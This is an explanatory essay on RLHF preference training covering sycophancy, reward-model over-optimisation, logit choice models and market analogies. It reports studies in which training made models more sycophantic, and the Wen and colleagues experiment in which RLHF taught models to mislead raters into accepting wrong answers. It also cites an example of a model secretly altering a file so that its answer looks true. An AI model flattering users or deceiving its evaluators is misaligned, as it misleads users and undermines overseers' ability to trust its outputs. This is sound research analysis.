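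Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose two agreeing answers are about equally popular when raters compare them directly, but one beats a correction 98% of the time while the other loses to the same correction 87% of the time. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results. Shapira and colleagues use choices like these to build a four-answer example in which B is positive (0.32), but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average.

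They also prove that this cannot happen if the bias is large compared with the fitting error. Suppose every probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions for pairs of agreeing and correcting answers are off by 2 percentage points on average. Then any B above 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers have the higher average score. A steady majority of about 56% for agreement would put B above that threshold.

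### Why a majority is not enough

A majority for agreement guarantees a positive B only if the majority is about the same size in every pair. Log-odds grow without limit as a result becomes more one-sided, so a rare pair in which agreement loses by a very large margin can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly.

Suppose a user believes that a herbal tea cures high blood pressure. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers offer mild encouragement, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten tells the user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and raters prefer the correction 99% of the time. Overall, the agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are

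$$0.9\times 0.41-0.1\times 4.60=-0.09$$

so the corrections have the higher average score. Very weak selection would make agreement less common, even though most choices favoured it.

This protection disappears quickly as selection grows stronger. In the example, the dangerous answers soon become so rare that they hardly matter, and the mild ones still score higher than the corrections. If half of the starting model's answers agree, the share that agrees begins to grow once β passes about 0.1 and reaches 57% at β = 1. A few terrible agreeing answers therefore do little to prevent sycophancy in practice. Excellent corrections can do more even when they are rare, and in the earlier example they reduced agreement to 26% at β = 2.

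### Testing reward models for a tilt

In the experiment described earlier, Shapira and colleagues estimated how often real reward models favour agreement. They scored 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, using three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. A prompt is tilted towards agreement if the endorsing answers have the higher average score.

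Roughly 30 to 40% of prompts were tilted in this way. On most prompts, the reward models gave corrections the higher average score. The proportions were similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Challenges such as "Are you sure?" produced slightly more tilt than tentative suggestions.

Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced it on the rest. This result does not support the broader claim that selecting for human approval always makes a model less accurate.

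The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score gaps. Shapira and colleagues also compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training with proximal policy optimisation. The trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that an overall increase can occur.

Anthropic's training gave mixed results too. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers less often followed users' mistaken suggestions or repeated wrong attributions of poems. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat wrong attributions more often and to bias its feedback more towards the user's opinion. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning on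 examples had probably contributed.

The reward model could have selected less sycophantic answers without further training. It did so consistently when Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. In a harder test, they drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases in which none of the answers corrected the mistake.

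The 30 to 40% figure from Shapira and colleagues is less certain than the direction of the effect. They produced the two groups of answers by instructing the language model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have scored well partly because they sounded more encouraging or confident, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for this. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

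Another gap is that the experiment starts with finished reward models and doesn't examine the raters' choices used to train them. A reward model might favour a false answer because raters preferred agreement, or because it lacks the information to identify the correction as true. The theory describes the first cause, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the second.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

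Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that this happens most when people rate answers to their own prompts, and that training on those ratings therefore produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' choices.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in five holds a certain misconception. Those who hold it prefer the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers that answer 35% of the time. If the user who stated the misconception also rates the answers, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons (log-odds of +0.85). If raters come from the general public, it wins only 42% (log-odds of −0.32). Training would push the model toward agreement in the first case and away from it in the second.

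The Chatbot Arena results are compatible with the conjecture, since its visitors vote on answers to their own questions and had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But across all claims, the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts, raters, instructions and answers, any of which could explain the contrast. A proper test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs, then train a model on each set of choices. The result would matter because the ratings that companies collect inside chat products come from the people who wrote the prompts.

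Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that led an AI judge to reward sycophantic answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on the judge's scores. Judging criteria that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. Values chosen at random, rather than for this effect, sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a developer can introduce sycophancy through the wording of the criteria alone.

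Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the difference in their training experiment. A sycophantic answer from a finished product therefore does not by itself show that preference training caused the sycophancy.

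### Over-optimisation

Sycophancy can occur even if the reward model predicts raters' preferences perfectly, because raters may prefer a false answer. Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly for a high reward-model score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It is caused by errors in the reward model.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed that training on predicted approval can reduce actual approval. They trained a series of models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties, with weaker penalties allowing stronger optimization. People then compared the models' summaries with ones written by the original posters. With light optimization, people liked the models' summaries more. As optimization grew stronger, their approval levelled off and then fell, although the reward model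 predicted continued improvement. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices, so a higher score indicated a worse summary.

Simpler measures fail in the same way. ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary, matched people's judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from a model fine-tuned on examples. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also reached peak quality sooner than selecting with a reward model, and that peak was much lower.

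### How quality rises and falls

Measuring the full curve with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored them with the gold model.

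They express the amount of selection as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the starting model's. For best-of-N, they calculate the divergence as

$$d^2=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The gold scores closely followed two curves, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model. The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly they are lost. Both have separate values for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

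To see what the first curve implies, take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Answers drawn (N) | Amount of selection (d) | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The result is best at d = a/(2b), which here is about 147 draws. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing the best of four, although the small reward model would give the chosen answer a far higher score.

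Random error in the scores can explain why true quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given score, the expected gain in quality is then

$$\text{gain in quality}=\text{gain in score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

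If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. More selection would still help, because the fraction is always positive.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model would learn to reward length, and selection would then favor answers far longer than anyone wants. Similarly, a reward model trained mostly on conversations in which the user was right could learn to reward agreement, and strong selection would then favor agreement even when the user was wrong.

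Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect. Quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for the only two sizes tested, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting model, although developers use it partly to keep answers within the range where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this result.

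They expect a larger benefit from collecting new comparisons during training. Splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k if the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. They calculated this gain from the fitted curve and did not test it experimentally.

### What later studies changed

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods of this kind, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so these methods also exploit features other than length.

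Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces them with one derived from theory. It proves an upper limit on how much true quality can improve, given the amount of selection and the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and shows that a suitable procedure can reach that limit. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and it held for both best-of-N and exponential reweighting. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that quality can peak and then fall, and it makes the limit easier to predict from the amount of preference data.

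As in the earlier experiments, the gold model stands in for raters, and its scores count as correct by definition. Such experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, but they cannot detect when the raters are wrong. More comparisons would reduce over-optimisation, but they would not remove sycophancy that comes from raters' choices, because a reward model that predicts those choices better also learns the raters' preference for agreement more exactly.

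## The comparison with a market, term by term

In the comparison with a market, outputs are the goods and raters are the buyers. The starting model is the supply, in which some outputs are plentiful and others scarce. The reward model is an estimate of demand, and the trained model's probabilities are the market shares. Preference training can go wrong because raters like the wrong thing or because the reward model misjudges what they like, and a company that sells to the public runs the same two risks.

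### Who makes the comparison

The full comparison seems to have no founding text. Several writers use parts of it, for different purposes.

The Processing Beliefs blog post *LLMs represent a win for utility theory* likens the reward model to a utility function, which gives each option a higher number the more a person wants it. Economists record what shoppers buy from what they can afford, then fit a utility function to the records. A reward model learns from raters' choices in much the same way. The post uses this likeness to defend economics against critics who objected that a realistic utility function would be too complex and context-dependent to be practical. Reward models suggest that a large network can learn one. The post does not describe outputs as competing for market share.

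The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), calls the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to whatever raters statistically seem to like. In market terms, this describes an estimate of demand, though Karpathy doesn't mention markets. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that companies' work on aligning models with human values often turns into product development, and that focus groups were the original RLHF.

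Other writers mean actual markets. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* lists reinforcement learning algorithms, some from the 1980s, that auction the right to act among the parts of a system. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) suggests dividing that right into separate goods, as real markets do. These systems have bids and prices, whereas preference training involves no bidding, so calling it a market is only a figure of speech.

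### One formula for choices and shares

The figure of speech has a mathematical basis. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of the logit model, which the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959 and the economist Daniel McFadden developed for consumer choice in 1973. If M is the menu of options, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A\mid M)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{B\in M}e^{r(B)}}$$

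In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) use dinner recipes to explain where the probabilities come from. Each recipe has a base score that is the same for everyone. Each person adds their own random bonus to every recipe and picks the one with the highest total. If the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly. Three recipes with base scores of 2, 1 and 0 would attract 67%, 24% and 9% of people. One person's probability of choosing a recipe is therefore also the recipe's market share in a large crowd.

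Xu and colleagues also give the reweighting formula for the ideally trained model, but they don't connect it to market shares. The connection takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a shop stocks n_y jars of each product y. A shopper gives every jar a total of βr(y) plus a separate Gumbel bonus, and takes the jar with the highest total. Each jar of y then has the logit probability, and there are n_y of them, so the product's market share is

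$$\text{share}(y)=\frac{n_y\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_z n_z\,e^{\beta r(z)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of jars turns n_y into the fraction of the shelf that y occupies. If that fraction equals the output's starting probability, π₀(y|x), the share becomes

$$\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}=\pi^*(y\mid x)$$

which is the reweighting formula. For the question about using 10% of the brain, a shelf of 100 jars would hold 30 blunt corrections, 20 detailed ones, 10 agreeable errors and 40 hedges. At β = 1, shoppers would take the agreeable error 37% of the time, the same share as under ideal training.

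This shop is strange, however, because its shoppers must feel differently about identical jars. Each extra jar of a product is another chance of a high bonus, so shoppers buy more of the product simply because the shelf holds more of it.

The selection pressure is also a problem for the comparison. Raters' actual choices correspond to β = 1, so of the two jokes described earlier, the one that 55% of people prefer would have a 55% market share. Training at InstructGPT's β = 50 would almost eliminate the other. A market would do the same only if people's personal bonuses were fifty times smaller, so that almost everyone preferred the same joke. The trained model's probabilities are therefore market shares in the ordinary sense only when selection is much weaker than InstructGPT's.

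### When two goods are nearly the same

The logit formula also has a known weakness. The ratio of option A's probability to option B's is always e^{r(A)−r(B)}, regardless of which other options are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Xu and colleagues show what is wrong with the formula by imagining a model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" have equal scores and each wins half the time. If "feline" is added as a third option with the same score as "cat", the formula gives each word one third, so "dog" drops from 50% to 33%. But a new word for cats doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so in reality "dog" would keep its 50%, while "cat" and "feline" would get about 25% each.

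This matters for language models because almost any answer can be reworded. Xu and colleagues tested the effect by training a small reward model on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were mostly short, and GPT-4's gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many there were.

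When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. With three GPT-4 answers per query instead of one, it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, although the simulated raters' tastes had not changed, and it predicted choices between pairs of new answers worse than chance.

In a pair, GPT-4's answer beats GPT-3.5's 70% to 30%, a score advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In a group of four, the three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer still gets 30%. A reward model that assumes logit choices therefore reverses the ranking and scores the GPT-3.5 answer higher by log(0.30/0.233), or 0.25.

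The experiment used a single prompt and no human raters, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. They also prove that the problem arises in a simplified population with two tastes. Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers are the kind the majority likes, and each query contains four answers. By their formula, training on enough data will push the model towards the minority's kind of answer if the majority is smaller than about 66% of the population.

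Most preference training avoids this fault because it compares answers in pairs. Larger menus occur, for instance, when software suggests several replies to a customer service worker, who sends one. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such choices into pairs, but they warn that this may have flaws of its own. In their four-answer example, the conversion would not be enough. The GPT-3.5 answer beats three GPT-4 answers each time a rater picks it but loses only once each time a rater picks a GPT-4 answer, so on average it would win 0.9 comparisons per query and lose 0.7. A full ranking solves the problem, because a rater who likes informative answers places all three GPT-4 answers above the short GPT-3.5 answer. InstructGPT's contractors supplied such rankings.

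Some methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a model's probabilities reflect the range of preferences in the population, so they would resemble market shares more closely than they do under RLHF. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, but there are 10 ways to word the first and 100 ways to word the second. Xu and colleagues' analysis implies that inclusive learning would express the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers, because these can be worded in more ways than short ones.

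### Where the terms stop matching

The table sets out each correspondence and where it fails.

| In a market | In preference training | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Outputs | People choose between them | No seller profits when one wins |
| Buyers | Raters | Their choices affect what becomes common | A company pays and instructs them |
| Supply | Starting model | A scarce output needs a higher score to become common | Making another copy of a text costs almost nothing |
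| Estimate of demand | Reward model | Both can use the logit formula | The data contain no prices or budgets |
| Market shares | Trained model's probabilities | The formulas agree at β = 1 | Strong selection gives the favourite nearly everything |
| Price | KL penalty, at best | It rises as an output becomes more common | Raters neither see it nor pay it |

The most important thing preference training lacks is prices. A shopper who pays £4 for a jar of jam shows that it is worth at least that much to them. A rater's choice shows only which answer they prefer, and training usually ignores how strongly they prefer it. The resulting scores measure how consistently raters agree. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a letter without a stray comma but hardly care about it, while 60% prefer a letter that includes an apology and care a great deal. The Bradley-Terry model gives the letter without the comma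 an advantage of 4.6 points and the letter with the apology an advantage of 0.4. With prices, an economist could discover that people would pay more for the apology.

The KL penalty behaves like a price in one way. As a high-scoring output becomes more common, its share of the penalty rises until its score minus that penalty is no higher than for other outputs, much as a product's price rises with demand. But the developer sets this price, and the raters never have to decide whether an answer is worth it.

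Contract raters also don't have to use what they choose. Someone who buys a leaking kettle discovers the leak when they use it and can choose another brand next time. A contractor who prefers a bad answer to a stranger's question moves on to the next comparison and may never learn of the mistake. People who rate replies to their own questions in a chat product are more like buyers, because they may use the answer.

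Unlike buyers in an ordinary market, raters are hired and generally told what to prefer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that companies generally give raters detailed instructions about which styles or values to put first. They ask whether professional raters follow these instructions or their own values, which can't be determined from the choices alone. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between deciding what one wants and judging which of two things is better. Shoppers do the first, while raters mostly do the second, often on subjects they would never have asked about.

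Finally, outputs do not respond to incentives. A jam maker who loses customers can change the recipe, cut the price or close, but when an answer is rejected, the training algorithm changes the model. The outputs also have no rival producers, since one company's model writes most of them and the same company decides how strongly to select among them. Companies do compete for users, but in a separate market with different buyers.

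A more literal market would need to give people something to spend. *marketic agents project intro* proposes virtual markets in which humans are the consumers. A commenter there concedes that sellers could trick them, but expects that they would buy information if any form of oversight is possible at all. Raters in preference training have no budget for buying information. They work with the answers and whatever research tools the company allows.

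### Which raters resemble buyers

Whether a rater is like a buyer depends partly on why the rater's choice counts. Coyne describes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, evidence, their own judgement gives the designers information about facts or about what a community prefers. In the third, authority, their choice counts because of who they are, for example a representative sample of the public. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature", because its decisions carry weight even with designers who think them wrong.

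The last column of the table is an addition to Coyne's scheme.

| Role | Whom to choose as raters | How to check their work | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' answers | An employee who buys for a company |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree | A product inspector |
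| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public taste | Do not require agreement | A participant in market research |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Do not require agreement | A member of a citizens' assembly |

None of these people is an ordinary buyer. Someone with authority resembles one in that their judgment stands, just as a shop cannot overrule a customer for having bad taste. But unlike a customer, who chooses only their own purchases, a mini-legislature decides for everyone.

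If the reward model is an estimate of demand, raters are most like participants in market research. They are a sample from which the company estimates what its customers, the users, would choose. The company should therefore recruit raters who resemble its users, ask them what they themselves prefer, and treat disagreement as information about how tastes vary.

Coyne quotes InstructGPT's developers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and by proxy to OpenAI's. In market terms, their contractors were buying for the company. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were closer to participants in market research, since Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and removed only a few for very poor work. But Anthropic still discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent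 judgement.

Unclear instructions can mix the roles within a single dataset. Coyne points out that a rater asked to judge whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's policy, their own understanding of these words or the standards of their community. Different raters may apply different standards, or the same rater may switch between questions. The choices don't show which role a rater had in mind, so the reward model combines judgments made in different roles into one score.

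The right role also depends on the question. Coyne would let designers decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, perhaps with help from raters who know what customers like. No tone is objectively right, so demand is a sensible term here. For a dose of medicine, Coyne wants evidence about facts, because a wrong dose is still wrong even if it is popular. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne favours authority, because the public has a claim to decide how such a system behaves.

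Coyne also warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping control of the result. The market comparison may make this easier, because calling raters buyers makes a flattering model look like a response to public demand, even though the company chose the raters, the instructions and the selection pressure.

### Panels, elections and breeding

The raters are more like a hired tasting panel than a crowd of shoppers. A food company pays its tasters, tells them what to judge, gives them free samples and then decides what to sell. This fits The Gradient's remark about focus groups and its complaint that preference training is aimed at making a chatbot that sounds good rather than one that is good. However, a panel tastes the recipe the company is considering, whereas in RLHF a reward model predicts how the raters would react to many answers that nobody has rated.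 Over-optimisation comes from errors in those predictions, so the comparison with a panel leaves out an important step.

When people's tastes differ, preference training is more like an election than a market. In a market, tea drinkers and coffee drinkers can each buy what they like. Preference training usually produces one model for everyone, so the minority gets the majority's choice, as in an election. Processing Beliefs predicts that companies will offer personalised models because they would be profitable, which would make the comparison with a market more accurate. The problem of dog, cat and feline also occurs in elections, when similar candidates split their supporters' votes and a less popular rival wins.

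Lambert and colleagues point out a deeper difficulty with combining preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A reward model produces a group ranking by giving every answer a single score, while a market doesn't need one because each buyer chooses separately.

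Even so, preference training would make a poor election. The company chooses the voters, and many of the model's future users have no vote. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had most pairs of answers judged by only one contractor each, so most pairs had no majority verdict. Contractors who judge which answer is more helpful may also not think of themselves as voting. Coyne suggests that if a company wants raters to exercise authority, it should ask them directly whether the system should be able to produce a given output.

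Selective breeding gives the best account of how the model's outputs change. A breeder chooses from the variation that already exists, and the chosen traits become more common. The animals don't try to win, and there are no prices. Features that happen to accompany the chosen ones also spread, as bullet points and length can in preference training. Breeders even use an equation with the same form as the one for noisy scores:

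$$\text{gain in the next generation}=\text{advantage of the chosen parents}\times\frac{\text{heritable variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If sheep with heavy fleeces owe half of their advantage to good pasture, their lambs inherit only the other half. The comparison with breeding is weaker on how variation arises. Sheep pass on their genes in new combinations, whereas outputs have no offspring, and new ones come from the whole model after training has changed its parameters. The comparison also doesn't explain how a company should combine the choices of raters who disagree, and the comparison with an election is more useful for that.

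### The marketplace of ideas

The best-known market metaphor for speech comes from a 1919 dissent by the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can win acceptance in open competition. Jiawei Zhang's *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) applies this to chatbots. In Zhang's account, claims compete in the training data, and those that appear more often gain a larger share of the model's output. Raters are more like regulators than buyers here, because Zhang groups RLHF with content filters and other human interventions, which can improve the result but become harmful in excess, as government interference can in public debate.

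Zhang uses the comparison to argue against rules that require chatbots to be perfectly accurate. In Zhang's view, the marketplace of ideas does not reliably favour truth, because falsehoods can spread widely, powerful groups have more influence, and people judge claims by their own loyalties. Chatbots inherit similar faults from their data. Zhang would therefore have them present competing views with reasons for each.

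Frequency in the training data measures how often people wrote something, but in Holmes's market, as Zhang describes it, the audience decides which ideas win. If a thousand websites copy a false claim about the brain, the claim becomes more common in the data even if it persuades no one. Pretraining therefore reflects the supply of ideas more than their acceptance. The raters are the first people in the process whose job is to compare a model's answers and choose between them. If any stage of training resembles Holmes's test, it is this one, which Zhang treats as outside interference.

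## The argument that this market rewards the appearance of quality

In Holmes's test, an idea succeeds if people accept it, and people can accept a false idea because it looks true. Critics of preference training make a similar point about raters. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes more common whatever raters choose.
2. Raters choose by what they can perceive when they judge.
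3. Accuracy is often not perceptible at that moment.
4. Appearing accurate is often easier to achieve than being accurate.
5. Therefore, selection favours the appearance of accuracy over accuracy itself.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that raters' preferences reflect fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so training creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". On this view, a change in a model's truthfulness would not affect its reward. This is too strong, because Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness helped an answer win in Anthropic's comparisons. The premises may still support a weaker conclusion.

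The reweighting formula supports premise 1, with two qualifications. Training follows the reward model's predictions rather than the raters' own judgements, and under weak selection an answer type that wins most comparisons can still become rarer. The main objection is that developers also use verifiable rewards, so raters no longer supply all of the training signal. The argument therefore applies only to the part of training that still depends on people's judgement, or on a model that imitates it.

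### What a rater can perceive

Premise 2 is true only if "perceive" includes what a rater learns by checking an answer. Read that way, it is hard to deny, since a rater has only the answer, their own knowledge and whatever they look up. Checking lets raters perceive more than style. A rater who runs a program sees whether it crashes, and one who opens a cited page sees whether it supports the claim. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often such checks reveal errors, which is the subject of premise 3.

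Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before they pay, and can judge an experience good, such as wine, once they consume it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Car repairs are the standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs and the owner never learns that the new engine was unnecessary.

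One answer from a language model can have qualities of all three kinds. Anyone can see whether a recipe is clearly written, and the cook finds out at dinner whether it tastes good. But if the answer also claims that the dish lowers cholesterol, the cook may never learn whether that is true. The problem is worse when a model can act on a computer, because the rater may not see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of a model that answers a question and secretly changes a file so that the answer appears to be true.

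The best-known account of hidden quality is Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*. In his example, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But only the owners know the quality of their own cars. At a price of 1, they offer only cars worth 1 or less to them. These have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay 1. In general, at any price p up to 2, the cars on offer are worth an average of

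$$1.5\times\frac{p}{2}=0.75\,p$$

to a buyer. This is always less than the price, so nobody trades. The good cars leave the market first because their owners refuse to sell at a price that reflects the average.

Preference training has no equivalent of these owners, because no one withholds the accurate answers. If raters cannot tell an accurate answer from a wrong one, they give both the same score, and reweighting doesn't change how often the model produces one relative to the other. Raters' inability to see quality therefore doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

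Another part of Akerlof's argument applies more directly. When buyers judge goods by a statistic about the whole group, a seller of poor goods benefits from the group's reputation. Raters may similarly favour answers with references, because such answers are more accurate on average. An answer with an invented reference gets the same benefit unless the rater checks the reference.

### A medical answer in three minutes

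Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and the combination can damage the kidneys. Suppose also that 60% of the starting model's answers give a warning and 40% wrongly say there is no risk. A rater without medical training has three minutes to compare two answers. The rater can see which is clearer, kinder and more confident, but probably doesn't know about the risk to the kidneys. Even a user who followed the wrong answer might not discover the harm for years, because kidney damage often causes no early symptoms.

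The effect of training depends on what else the rater responds to. In the table, polished writing or a reassuring message each adds one point to an answer's score. In the last two rows, the rater also faintly senses that something is wrong with inaccurate answers, which lowers their scores by half a point. This rater would choose an accurate answer over an otherwise equally attractive inaccurate one 62% of the time.

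| What affects the score | Accurate answers at the start | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, equally common in accurate and wrong answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polish, present in 25% of accurate and 50% of wrong answers | 60% | 54% | 45% |
| Polish as in the row above, and a half-point penalty for errors | 60% | 66% | 79% |
| Reassurance, present in half of the wrong answers and no accurate ones, and a half-point penalty for errors | 60% | 57% | 39% |

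When some accurate answers are also polished, even raters with only a faint sense of accuracy can give those answers the highest scores, and very strong selection would then make nearly every answer accurate. Reassurance has the opposite effect because this user does face a risk, so any answer that denies it is wrong. The reassuring wrong answers score half a point more than the accurate ones, so very strong selection would eliminate the warnings.

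For premise 4, an answer is "easy to achieve" in preference training if the starting model already produces it fairly often. When a model doesn't know something, it may produce hundreds of fluent wrong answers for every correct one, and it can invent a reference just by copying the format. But when it does know the answer, giving the correct answer is often the easiest way to look right, because a wrong one needs false supporting claims that are consistent with each other. As models learn more, premise 4 should therefore apply to fewer of the questions people ask now. People may also start asking harder questions, whose answers raters would find harder to check.

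### An experiment on misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read its roughly 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

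The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. The first used a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same kind of task, and the second used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
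|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

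Wen and colleagues gave raters on the reading task a reason to try by paying them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result.

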